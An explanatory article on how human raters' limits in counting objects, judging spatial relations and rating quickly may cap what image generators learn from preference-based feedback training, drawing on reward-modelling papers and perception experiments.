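# Perceptual limits of human raters as a ceiling on what AI models learn from feedback

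## How could a rater's perception limit what a model learns?

Human feedback training adjusts an AI model, such as a chatbot or an image or video generator, so that its outputs score higher by human judgment. The judgments come from raters, who compare, score or label the outputs, often quickly. People who look quickly have trouble seeing the exact number of objects when there are more than about four, how several objects are arranged, and small inconsistencies across a long video or text. If raters miss such a property, their judgments may contain little information about it for the model to learn from.

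Suppose someone asks an image generator for seven apples on a wooden table and gets two images. One has seven apples in flat, greyish light, and the other is prettier but has eight. A rater with a few seconds to compare them picks the prettier one. The recorded choice is the same whether the rater missed the eighth apple or saw it and didn't mind.

### From a click to a trained model

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. Asking a person to judge everything the system did would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict the contractors'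 choices and used it to score the system's behavior.

Image models can learn from raters through the same steps. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started with 10,000 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine images. Raters ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine images gives up to 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. In two months, the team collected 136,892 pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then adjusted the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images that the reward model scored higher.

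Most reward models of this kind rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks output A over output B. The reward model gives each output a score, r(A) or r(B), which is a single number that depends on both the prompt and the image. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If A leads by one point, P is about 0.73, and if A leads by three, P is about 0.95. Only the difference matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so adding a hundred points to both scores doesn't change P. Christiano and his co-workers compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

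Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all pairs. If seven raters in ten pick the eight-apple image, the best fit for that pair alone scores the image ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the other. This gap doesn't show why the raters picked it, so the reward model can only infer from many thousands of other pairs which features tend to go with being chosen. The source of the labels, human or not, therefore determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about preference data in general.

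Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system made some allowance for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the difference between the clips. This assumption is reasonable for slips of the finger and lapses in attention, but it fits less well if most raters overlook the same object in a clip.

In the last step, the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator so that high scores become more common. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, define the goal as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from its starting model. The raters' opinions reach the generator only through that score. If the reward model scores an image of seven apples no higher than an image of eight, this training does not push the generator to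 draw seven.

Since 2017 the method has grown in scale but kept the same basic form. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same Bradley–Terry formula to about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of competing models. It also used a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each prompt, which a vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and answers in text) answered for every image.

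### Rewards that a program can check

For a property like number there is an alternative to asking people at all. A checked reward is a training score that a program or an object detector computes by testing a stated property. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) gives a common version for counting:

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

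When a prompt asks for seven apples and a detector counts them, an image with seven scores 1 and an image with eight scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The lighting on the table does not affect the score, and the detector's accuracy does not decline after the hundredth pair of images, as a human rater's might.

Detectors are trained models and make mistakes. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) remove this source of error by using plain Python functions that work on the pixels. To test whether one group of shapes lies to the left of another, the function averages the horizontal positions of the shapes in each group and compares the difference between the averages with a fixed margin. A gap in the right direction that is smaller than the margin earns partial credit. However, the method can only read scenes of coloured circles,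 squares and triangles, and nobody has a pixel function for objects such as apples.

A checked reward also depends on the rule someone wrote. Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that the official scoring rule of GenEval, a widely used test of whether images contain the right objects, accepts "at least" the requested number. Eight apples pass under that rule but fail under the stricter one that Zhang and Liu use.

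Checked rewards are useful here mainly for comparison. A researcher can train one copy of a generator on human preferences and another on a checked count, then compare the two to see how much is lost by relying on human raters.

### What makes a limit perceptual

A rater can misjudge the apples for reasons that have little to do with eyesight. If the prompt asks for seven Cox's Orange Pippin apples, many raters will see every apple clearly but not know whether the variety is right, which is a limit of knowledge. If the prompt asks for twice as many apples as pears and three fewer pears than plums, a rater may see everything and still make an arithmetic mistake, which is a limit of reasoning. Some raters also make mistakes because they just want to finish the queue.

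A rater reaches a perceptual limit when the evidence is on the screen but the rater does not see it. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* reports that observers missed 20–40% of the items in a laboratory search task modelled on the abnormalities that radiologists overlook. The items were plainly visible, and the observers knew they were looking for them.

The line between errors of perception and other errors is not sharp. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) divides such misses into errors of perception and errors that come after it. Suppose the prettier of two images shows eight apples, one too many, and a rater votes for it anyway. A rater who sees "a heap of apples" without resolving each one has made an error of perception. The error comes after perception if the rater sees eight but forgets the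 number while studying the second image, or half-suspects that there is one too many but doesn't trust the suspicion enough to vote against the prettier image.

Experiments can separate some of these cases. One method adds trials in which the target is absent, to distinguish poor sensitivity from reluctance to say "yes, I saw it". Another makes people who report noticing nothing answer a question about the target anyway. If they answer better than chance, they took in some of the information. A rater's preference vote may likewise carry less information about the count than the rater took in. Nartker and colleagues stress that training or better incentives can fix excessive caution, while a true perceptual limit calls for a change in the display or in how people search it.

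Effort is harder to separate from perception. Nearly any adult can count eight apples by pointing at them, and miscounts come from not doing so. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe three kinds of rater failure: simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care; missing evidence, as with a robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object; and tasks that are too hard to judge even with full information and ample time. They class the third kind as fundamental, meaning that only a method outside human feedback training would fully solve it, and the other two as tractable. But they add that a shortage of time or attention can produce "effective partial observability", in which the rater has the evidence but judges as if it were missing. A glance judgment, made in a few seconds without deliberate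 counting or point-by-point checking, is an example. Under their classification, the miscounted apples should be a fixable problem.

### Three readings

If models trained on human feedback turn out to be unreliable at counting or placing objects, the failure has at least three possible interpretations.

On the **ceiling reading**, human feedback cannot teach the property, however much of it developers collect. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gives this idea a formal shape by treating the rater as a channel of limited capacity. In its simplest case, where one answer is right and all the others are equally wrong, the bound is

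error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

M is the number of equally likely possibilities the judgment must distinguish, and C is the information, in bits, that the rater passes on. If there are sixteen possible counts, log₂ M is 4. A rater who glances at images and can only sort them into "few" and "many" passes on one bit, which gives a lower bound of one half on the error rate. With three bits, the bound falls to zero. The number of labels is not in the formula, which is why Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the error rate below the bound.

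That conclusion assumes that C is fixed. If many raters each notice a little independently, together they pass on more than any one of them, so the formula should use the group's combined capacity. The bound therefore supports a ceiling only where raters share blind spots or where none of them sees anything. Giving each rater more time would also raise C, and a limit that can be raised this way is not strictly a ceiling.

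On the **cost reading**, quick ratings teach the property slowly and careful ratings teach it well. Suppose the two apple images are equally pretty, one rater in five notices the count and votes for the image with seven, and the rest choose at random. The correct image gets 60% of the votes on average, and about a hundred votes are enough to distinguish that from an even split with fair confidence. If only one rater in fifty notices, the expected share is 51%, and the same confidence takes about 10,000 votes. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fraction of raters who notice. If no one notices, no number of votes is enough, so the ceiling reading is in a way the extreme case of the cost reading.

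*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes misses that occur at random from misses that recur whenever the target is in a certain place in a certain scene. Collecting more votes averages out the random misses, but not those that recur across raters.

On the **other-cause reading**, the limit comes mostly from something other than the raters' perception. The generator or the reward model may have learned little about exact numbers in pretraining, the long first stage of training on images and text, or its design may handle them badly. The votes may also mix beauty with correctness, a possibility that Su and her co-authors emphasize. The two images in a preference pair usually differ in style, visible flaws and correctness, so a reward model can predict the choices fairly well from looks without learning to count. Ban and colleagues add that preference votes contain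 little information about properties that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested object is present.

Sometimes the mixing comes from the raters' instructions. Xu and colleagues told their raters that for most tasks fidelity, which covers realism and beauty, matters more than the match between image and text. The exception was an image that clearly matched the text better and was only slightly worse otherwise. A rater who counted all eight apples could still have followed these instructions and ranked the prettier image first.

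### Telling the readings apart

A reward model that cannot count is consistent with all three readings, so the observations that help tell them apart come from cases where only one link in the chain changes.

| Change | Ceiling | Cost | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters get ample time and count deliberately | Votes still carry almost no information about the count | Votes follow the count much better, and the reward model improves | Little change in the reward model |
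| Developers collect a hundred times more quick votes | No gain | Slow gain | No gain, unless the new pairs separate beauty from correctness |
| Raters stay quick but answer only "which image has seven?" | Close to chance | Somewhat above chance | Mostly right |
| A program relabels the same pairs by their true count | Reward model learns to count | Reward model learns to count | Still fails if pretraining or design is at fault; learns if mixing was |

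The second row deserves some caution, because a curve that stays flat as votes accumulate could come from a perceptual ceiling or from raters mixing beauty with correctness. The third row helps distinguish the two by removing beauty from the question while still giving raters only a glance. A milder version of this idea is already in use. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) describes asking raters a separate question about image quality, so that they can give their opinion of the picture without mixing it into their verdict on whether it matches the prompt.

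Su and colleagues apply a similar test to the reward model itself, keeping the image fixed and varying the text. For example, they pair a photograph of seven apples with the caption "seven apples" and then with "eight apples", and the reward model should score the true caption higher. Any part of the score that comes from the image alone is the same in both cases, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference reflects how well the model judges whether the text fits the image. Running the test before and after preference training helps locate the cause of a failure. If the model fails before training, the likely cause is pretraining or design. If it passes before training and fails afterwards, the preference pairs have weakened this ability, though the test cannot show whether the raters' perception or their preferences were responsible.

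The pattern of errors across different numbers could help show whether a model's counting limit comes from its raters. People recognise up to about four items almost without error, an ability called subitizing. If a model inherited its limit from raters who only glanced at images, it should count small numbers well and start to make errors at about five. A sharp rise in errors at that point would be good evidence of inheritance. A gradual decline would be much weaker evidence, because captions that state an exact large number may well be rare in pretraining data, which would make large counts harder even if no one had ever rated an image.

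## What can people count and locate at a glance?

Adults have three ways of telling how many things they see. They can subitize up to about four items, which means seeing the number at once. With more, they can count one by one or make a fast but approximate estimate.

Answer times distinguish subitizing from counting. Pomè, Anobile and colleagues (2019) report in *Different reaction-times for subitizing, estimation, and texture* that each extra dot adds 40 to 100 milliseconds to the answer time up to four dots, and 250 to 350 milliseconds after that. At those rates, a person takes about 1 to 1.4 seconds longer to count eight apples than to subitize four.

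Estimating avoids that cost but loses precision as the number grows. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, showed 13 people coloured dots for half a second and had them type how many there were. A screen full of other dots came before and after, to wipe out any lingering image. For 6 to 28 dots, the spread of the answers grew in proportion to the number. This pattern is Weber's law, and the Weber fraction measures how steep the growth is:

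Weber fraction = standard deviation of the estimates / true number

Liu and colleagues found values between 0.15 and 0.31, depending on how many colours were on the screen and when people learned which colour to report. At 0.15, a person who glances at twenty apples is typically off by three, or by about one if there are only seven.

An error of one apple is enough to confuse seven with eight, but a glance still gives some information. Suppose a rater glances at the two images of apples and, when asked which one has seven, picks the one whose estimate is closer to seven. If the estimates scatter around the true numbers in a bell curve, the rater is right about 64% of the time with a Weber fraction of 0.15 and about 58% of the time with a fraction of 0.25. Roughly 50 to 160 such answers would be enough to tell the two images apart with fair confidence. Learning this way is slow, as the cost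 reading describes, and it depends on the raters' errors being independent and centred on the truth.

### Seeing too few

People's errors in counting larger groups are often biased in one direction. In *Individuation of objects and object parts rely on the same neuronal mechanism* (Poncet, Caramazza and Mazza, 2016), people reported how many bumps stuck out from the edge of a half disc. They made errors on fewer than 10% of trials with up to three bumps. With five bumps, they answered "four" on 40% of trials and "five" on 60%. In a second experiment, which used notches instead of bumps and placed them closer to the centre of the screen, people made errors on fewer than 10% of trials with up to four notches. The limit therefore applies to the parts of one object as well as to separate objects, so it can affect anyone checking the number of legs on a drawn insect or spokes on a wheel.

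When raters tend to undercount, a majority vote can favor the wrong image. Suppose every rater sees, on average, one apple fewer than there are, so the image with seven apples looks like it has six and the image with eight looks like it has seven. With the same Weber fraction of 0.15, each rater picks the correct image, the one with seven, only about 42% of the time, so the majority chooses the image with eight. An error that most raters make in the same direction is a shared bias, and collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain.

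A bias of one apple is about what *Enumerating the forest before the trees* (Melcher, Huber-Huber and Wutz, 2020) reports for groups of this size. Participants saw six to eight items in a brief flash, and their answers averaged about six. But the direction of the bias depends partly on the range of numbers in the session. When other participants typed estimates for groups of 11 to 35, they guessed too high for the smallest groups and too low for the largest. In the condition that gave them the most time, they overestimated groups of 11 to 15 by about 3 and underestimated groups of 31 to 35 by almost 10. Raters see a different mix of images, with no fixed range of numbers, so we can't infer the size of their bias from these laboratory results.

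### How fast subitizing works

To test whether subitizing is as instant as it feels, Melcher and his co-authors needed a way to interrupt it. Eighteen people looked at a tangle of 1,080 short black lines. After a delay, one or more Xs made of the same kind of line appeared on top of the tangle for 50 ms, and then the screen went white. If the tangle and the Xs appear together, nobody can pick out the Xs. The longer the tangle has been on the screen alone, the better the visual system can separate the Xs from it, so the delay controls how much useful time people get.

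The delay that people needed to answer correctly on 75% of trials rose with each item:

| Number of Xs | Delay for 75% correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 ms |
| 2 | 73 ms |
| 3 | 110 ms |
| 4 | 209 ms |

These figures are the delays between the tangle and the Xs. The Xs were always visible for 50 ms. At the shortest delays, people who saw three Xs often answered two or four, so they seem to have been estimating. At longer delays, their answers converged on the right number.

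The results were different for larger groups of items. The same people judged which of two displays had more items, with 11 to 35 in the first. They were right about 80% of the time whether the delay was 33 ms or 200 ms, so people get a rough impression of number almost at once.

*Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics* (Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi, 2024) cites earlier studies in which estimates became more precise, and underestimation shrank, when people saw a display for longer. Melcher's group found that underestimation grew with the delay. The two findings may not conflict, because the other studies kept the objects on the screen for longer. A rater's situation is closer to the one in those studies.

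### What breaks subitizing

Subitizing requires attention, which raters also need for other parts of their task, so it may be unreliable even though a hurried rater has far more than 209 ms.

Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, flashed a ring of striped patches for 200 ms around a diamond made of four coloured triangles. Fourteen people reported how many of the patches were high in contrast, from one to eight. In some blocks they first had to answer a question about the diamond. The easy question was whether it contained red, and the hard one was whether two triangles of a given colour lay along a given diagonal. The images were the same either way. Adding the easy question lowered accuracy for one to four patches, and the hard question lowered it further. For seven and eight patches, accuracy was at chance, one in eight.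 A rater comparing the light, style and faces in two pictures is also doing a second task, although nobody has measured how heavy that load is.

A second kind of object can also make counting less accurate. In the dot experiments of Liu and colleagues, people made errors on fewer than 3% of trials when they reported one to four dots and all the dots were the same colour. When the screen also held dots of other colours, they made errors on 8% to 37% of trials, even if they knew beforehand which colour to report. They were nearly perfect again when they reported the total and ignored colour. This suggests that "three green apples and two red ones" is harder to check at a glance than you'd expect from such small numbers. Most of the extra errors disappeared in a follow-up experiment in which the target colour stayed the same from trial to trial. Raters don't get that help, because what they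 have to count can change with each prompt.

Comparing two groups at the same time also interferes with subitizing. In *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people whether there were more red or more green dots. When both groups appeared together for 250 ms, people chose wrongly on about 20% of trials with two against three or three against four dots. Placing the groups on separate sides did not restore near-perfect accuracy. When the groups appeared one after the other, for 250 ms each with a 1.5-second pause between them, errors almost vanished. Of all the laboratory tasks, this one is closest to rating a pair of images, and it uses numbers that people can normally subitize. However, the dots appeared only briefly, whereas a rater can look at the left image and then the right one, which makes the comparison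 sequential.

### One system or two?

Researchers disagree about why small numbers are so much easier to count. Some think people have a separate system that picks out individual objects and can hold about four. Others think a single system handles all numbers and works best on small ones. The answer bears on whether raters' limit of four is fixed or changes with the picture and the time available.

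*Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* lays out two hypotheses, one of which is the simplest version of the single-system view: subitizing is ordinary estimation, and Weber's law makes the errors on small numbers too small to notice. But with a Weber fraction of 0.15, estimates for four dots would have a standard deviation of 0.6, and a person who rounded them to the nearest whole number would be wrong about 40% of the time. For three dots, the error rate would be about 27%. People looking at dots of one colour are wrong less than 3% of the time, so either another process is involved or the single system does not follow Weber's law for small numbers.

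Vetter and colleagues still favoured a single system for small and large numbers. When people had only the counting task to do, the Weber fraction was about the same from one patch to eight, with no jump at four. Attention load harmed performance in both ranges. But their displays always mixed the target patches with other patches. The two-colour experiments suggest that such mixtures can force people to estimate even two or three items, which would remove the jump. That explanation is incomplete, because Vetter's targets looked the same on every trial, the condition in which subitizing mostly survived.

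Cheyette and Piantadosi have a more sophisticated single-system account, which starts from the observation that people need small numbers far more often than large ones. The frequency of a number n falls roughly as 1/n², so seven comes up about one forty-ninth as often as one. A system with a fixed information capacity does best by devoting it to the common cases, which makes small numbers exact and large ones approximate. In the 2024 version, written with Shengyi Wu, the system represents where the objects are, not how many there are, and the number comes from adding them up.

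The model treats a scene as a grid of possible places, 49 of them in the experiments. Before looking, a person expects any particular scene with n objects with a probability proportional to

1 / (n² × number of ways to arrange n objects on the grid)

The number of bits needed to record a scene exactly is −log₂ of its probability. There are 18,424 ways to place three objects on 49 squares and almost 86 million ways to place seven. An exact record takes about 18 bits for three objects and 33 for seven. If a person's capacity lies between the two, they can record three objects exactly, but they can't distinguish a scene of seven from similar scenes, some with six objects and some with eight. Subitizing and Weber's law both follow from this limit, and so does the effect of time. A shorter look supplies fewer bits, so even small groups become uncertain, much as in Melcher's experiment.

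Cheyette and colleagues tested this by asking 100 people to locate a change among a set of objects and, in a separate task, to estimate how many objects there were. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, and the information capacities the researchers inferred from the two tasks were practically the same.

The 2024 dot-comparison study instead suggests that people use separate systems for small and large groups. When people compared small groups shown one after the other, their efficiency did not correlate significantly with their efficiency on large groups. It should have if both tasks drew on one capacity. When the small groups appeared together, the correlation was strong. Liu and colleagues conclude that people fall back on a separate estimation system when subitizing fails. But with 16 participants, the missing correlation is weak evidence, and the researchers'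 own statistical measure falls in the range where the data don't clearly support either a correlation or its absence.

On both accounts, raters can't count seven or eight objects exactly at a glance. Both also imply, for different reasons, that the limit can fall below four when a scene is crowded or the rater's attention is elsewhere. This weakens the test for a sharp rise in a model's errors at five objects. If raters can't subitize in pictures with several kinds of objects, a model that inherited their errors could begin to fail at two or three, and the rise could be gradual.

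### Left of, above and below

Raters can't catch errors of position by counting objects. If a prompt asks for a lamp to the left of a vase, a picture with the lamp on the right still has the right number of each object, so the rater has to notice where the lamp is relative to the vase.

*Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision* (Roth and Franconeri, 2012) explains why this may take an extra step. The parts of the visual system that recognise objects pool information over wide areas. When attention is spread over a red ball and a green ball, they can register that something red and something green are side by side, but not which is on the left. If attention then moves to the red ball, the visual system also registers that attention is now on red and that it just moved left, which together indicate that red is on the left. On this account, people work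 out the relation from the direction their attention moved, and each movement gives them the position of one object relative to one other.

To test the idea, the two researchers asked questions such as "Is red left of green?" and showed one of the balls up to 233 ms before the other to draw attention to it. People answered about 16 ms faster when the ball named first in the question also appeared first, and about 19 ms faster in a version with "above" and "below". These effects are small, given that answers took about three quarters of a second. They show that attention influences the judgment, but not that the judgment requires a shift of attention.

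Yuan, Uttal and Franconeri (2016), in *Are Categorical Spatial Relations Encoded by Shifting Visual Attention between Objects?*, tracked participants' eyes as they viewed two coloured circles, one above the other. The circles appeared for 250 ms, long enough for one eye movement at most. Participants also had to keep four letters in mind, to stop them from describing the scene to themselves in words. They then saw one of the circles alone and said whether it had been the upper or the lower one. When their gaze started between the circles, their first eye movement usually went up, and they answered 86 ms faster about the upper circle. When they were asked only which colours they had seen, neither circle had an advantage. The attention-shift account predicts this pattern. When their gaze started on one of the circles, the results were less clear, and the researchers describe them as consistent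 with the account but also with other explanations.

People in that experiment got the position right 97% of the time, so a single relation between two plain objects is easy to judge, even in a quarter of a second.

A rater can apparently judge where one object is relative to another without looking back and forth between them. In *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension* (Burigo and Knoeferle, 2015), people heard German sentences such as "The box is above the sausage" while looking at three objects in a column, and judged whether each sentence was true. They looked back from the sausage to the box on only 22% of trials under time pressure, compared with 91% without it, but about 3% of their answers were wrong in both cases. In another experiment, the box disappeared once the person had looked away from it, and accuracy did not suffer. People seem to look back to double-check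 when they have time.

This doesn't refute the attention-shift account, because attention can move while the eyes stay still. Burigo and Knoeferle describe a brain-recording study by Franconeri's group in which people kept their eyes still while judging whether one coloured shape was to the left of another. An electrical signal that tracks which side people are attending to pointed one way 200 to 300 ms after the shapes appeared and the other way by about 400 ms. Franconeri co-authored most of the direct tests of the account, so more support from other laboratories would strengthen it.

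The evidence that relations are slow to check is broader and comes mainly from visual search. Burigo and Knoeferle report that when people look for a plus above a dash among pairs with the dash on top, search time rises with the number of pairs. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with looking for a red bar among green ones, which people can do across the whole display at once. They conclude from a series of such studies that people may be able to process only one relation at a time.

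If so, checking time should grow with the number of relations in the prompt. This is an inference from the search results and the theory, since the experiments on attention shifts used single pairs. If a prompt asks for a lamp left of a vase, a clock above the vase and a cat below the lamp, a rater comparing two images has six relations to check, three in each image. Roth and Franconeri's participants took three quarters of a second for each answer, including the key press. At that rate, six checks would take about four and a half seconds, or less without the key presses.

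Some arrangements don't require this effort. People recognise a face with the eyes above the mouth as a single familiar pattern, and Roth and Franconeri suggest that a few shapes close together can work the same way if they form an outline such as an L. A rater will notice at once that a face is upside down, but a lamp and a vase that have been swapped won't look odd, because they have no usual arrangement.

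### When the rater can keep looking

Most of these experiments used flashes to prevent counting, which is why Vetter's team chose 200 ms. Poom, Lindskog and colleagues (2019) note in *Grouping effects in numerosity perception under prolonged viewing conditions* that most studies of number use extremely short displays, while people outside the laboratory look at scenes freely and for longer. To study estimation under long viewing without letting people count, they had to make each dot vanish after a moment and reappear elsewhere.

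The apples in a generated image stay in place, so a rater can count them one by one. At 250 to 350 ms for each apple past the fourth, counting seven in one image and eight in the other adds about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds to the comparison. Real pictures probably take longer, because the timing comes from dots on plain backgrounds and apples in a bowl overlap. Even so, the laboratory limits seem to slow raters down more than they cap what raters can count, and whether raters do the counting depends on how long they look and what they do with the time.

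Raters may not realize that they need more time. Roth and Franconeri suggest that people can work out a spatial relation so quickly when they want it that it seems to have been there all along. A rater may therefore feel that the whole picture is clear without having checked where a lamp is. Estimates of number can mislead in the same way, because a rater who sees eight apples as seven has no reason to count them. Extra time helps only if something, such as a question about the count, prompts the rater to use it.

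## How long do raters look, and how often are their labels wrong?

Counting the apples in both images would take a rater about two extra seconds, which is a lot in some rating jobs. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) describe how their company, Rapidata, collected over two million votes on images from four generators. About 144,000 people voted through mobile apps. When they were asked which of two images they preferred or which looked more plausible, a session of up to three choices took 12.5 seconds on average. A session with three choices therefore left a little over four seconds for each, about as long as Christiano's contractors took in 2017.

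When asked which image better matched the prompt, voters took about 15 seconds to make two choices. The first was a test with an obvious answer, meant to catch inattentive voters. For each choice, voters had to read the prompt, which appeared word by word, and then compare the images. They had time to count the apples in an image, but probably not to check several other objects and their positions as well. Anyone who answered faster than a set minimum had to wait five seconds before continuing, which discourages random tapping but doesn't ensure that voters count the objects.

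Voters saw the prompt only when the question was about matching it. In the other two tasks they could not know that someone had asked for seven apples, so their votes don't measure whether an image has the requested number, and more viewing time would not change that. The question also affected the results. According to the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the generator Flux.1 would beat DALL-E 3 in about 55% of preference votes but in only just over half of the votes on matching the prompt.

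Academic studies usually give raters longer. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fit images. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues paid online workers five cents to score an image for realism and for its match to the prompt. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had 15 people compare paintings on several qualities, with a minimum of 10 seconds per pair. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues used four rating forms in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), from a choice between two images to a check of every word in the prompt.

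| Study | Task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | Choose the preferred image | About 4 s in a full session |
| Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | Choose the better match to a prompt | About 7.5 s |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Rate how well a caption fits | About 10 s |
| *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* | Answer two yes-or-no questions about one image | Under 15 s |
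| Otani and colleagues | Give one image two scores | 14–18 s (median) |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Compare two paintings | 21–28 s (median) |
| Wiles and colleagues | Fill in one of four forms | About 89 s |

The last figure is an average over 108,000 answers, which took 2,675 hours in total. It is similar to the one to two minutes per annotation in the human check of GenEval. The longest times in the table are about twenty times the shortest, and the term "human feedback" is used for both.

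### Hurried raters agree less and find fewer faults

To see whether longer looks go with better labels, researchers often measure how well raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead, because people who answer at random also agree sometimes. A common remedy is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, write it as

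α = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If half of all answers are "yes", chance produces 50% agreement and alpha is 0.8. If 90% of answers are "yes", chance produces 82% agreement and alpha is about 0.44.

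Otani and her co-authors compared groups of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each group scored 100 generated images and 100 real photographs. Workers in one group only needed a long record of approved work. They took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their agreement was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.11 for realism and 0.10 for the match to the prompt. Workers in another group had "Masters" status, which Amazon gives to workers who perform well. They took a median of 25 seconds, and their alphas were 0.53 for realism and 0.44 for the match to the prompt.

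The faster group was also more lenient. On a scale of one to five, it gave the generated images an average of 3.81 for realism, while the slower group gave them 2.65. The two groups differed much less on the real photographs, at 4.78 and 4.58. We would expect this pattern if hurried people overlook flaws. A missed flaw always raises the score, so hurried raters would share an upward bias.

However, the groups contained different people, so time may not be the cause. The faster workers may have been less skilled, less fluent in English or not trying. Otani and colleagues also saw many submissions that seemed to come from automated tools, which some workers use to complete more tasks. Giving the same people different amounts of time would test the effect of time more directly.

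Raters don't necessarily slow down when the task gets harder. In the main study, whose workers all had Masters status, the median time was 18 seconds for ordinary photo captions and 14 seconds for DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agreement between raters (alpha) on how well the image matched the prompt fell from 0.48 to 0.19. Every task paid the same, so a worker who spent longer on a hard prompt earned less per hour. Some DrawBench images may also have failed so plainly that raters didn't need to look for long, but then they should have agreed more.

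### What happens when raters are told to count

Results are much better when raters count objects. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) built a test called GeckoNum from images by twelve generators. They trained 25 people and asked them questions such as "How many koalas are in the image?" Five people typed an answer for each image without seeing the prompt, so the requested number couldn't influence their answers.

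All five raters gave the same number for 77.5% of images, at least four did for 87.9%, and at least three did for 96.5%. Alpha was 0.865. These figures imply that about 8% of individual answers differed from the most common answer for the same image, and that any two raters gave the same number about 87% of the time.

Many of the disagreements that Kajić and colleagues examined were about what counts as one object. The instructions were to count half a coconut as a half, but two of the five raters counted it as a whole. In an image of eggs, three raters answered "four" and two answered "zero". When the researchers asked about such cases, some raters said that a fried egg is a dish and no longer an egg. For a picture of ants that had partly merged, the answers ranged from 1.5 to 2.5. Looking longer would not settle the count, because the generator did not draw separate ants.

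Other cases look more like failures to see or count. Five raters gave five different answers, from 6 to 9, for a group of distorted paperclips. In another image, everyone agreed that there were six chocolates and one fish. But when asked how many chocolates were to the left of the fish, raters answered 4, 0, 0, 2 and 0. The researchers expected 4, and a majority vote would have recorded 0. Adding a spatial relation turned an easy count into a wrong label here, though this is only one example and the raters may have misread the question.

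The most plausible reason for the high overall agreement is that most raters counted correctly. A count can take many values, so people who guess carelessly are unlikely to choose the same one. Still, five people can make the same mistake. The overall agreement also doesn't prove that people counted seven or eight objects accurately, because many of the prompts asked for five or fewer, and people can recognize most of those numbers at a glance.

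In a second task from the same study, on estimation, raters chose the line that best described an image, such as "there are more samosas than cookies". They were told to answer quickly and not to count each object. All five raters agreed in 74.7% of cases, almost as often as in the counting task. A quick look seems to be enough for a coarse comparison, but the raters had only three to five lines to choose from, and the choice seldom depended on distinguishing seven objects from eight.

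### Why disagreement is not the same as error

People agree much less often when they choose the image they prefer. Xu and colleagues found that two of their trained annotators made the same choice 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time.

Suppose each pair of images had a right answer, and each rater found it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For them to agree 65.3% of the time, p would have to be about 0.78, so 22% of the labels would be wrong. But the agreement rate alone can't establish that the labels are wrong, because the rate would be the same if nobody made a mistake and 78% of people preferred the same image in each pair.

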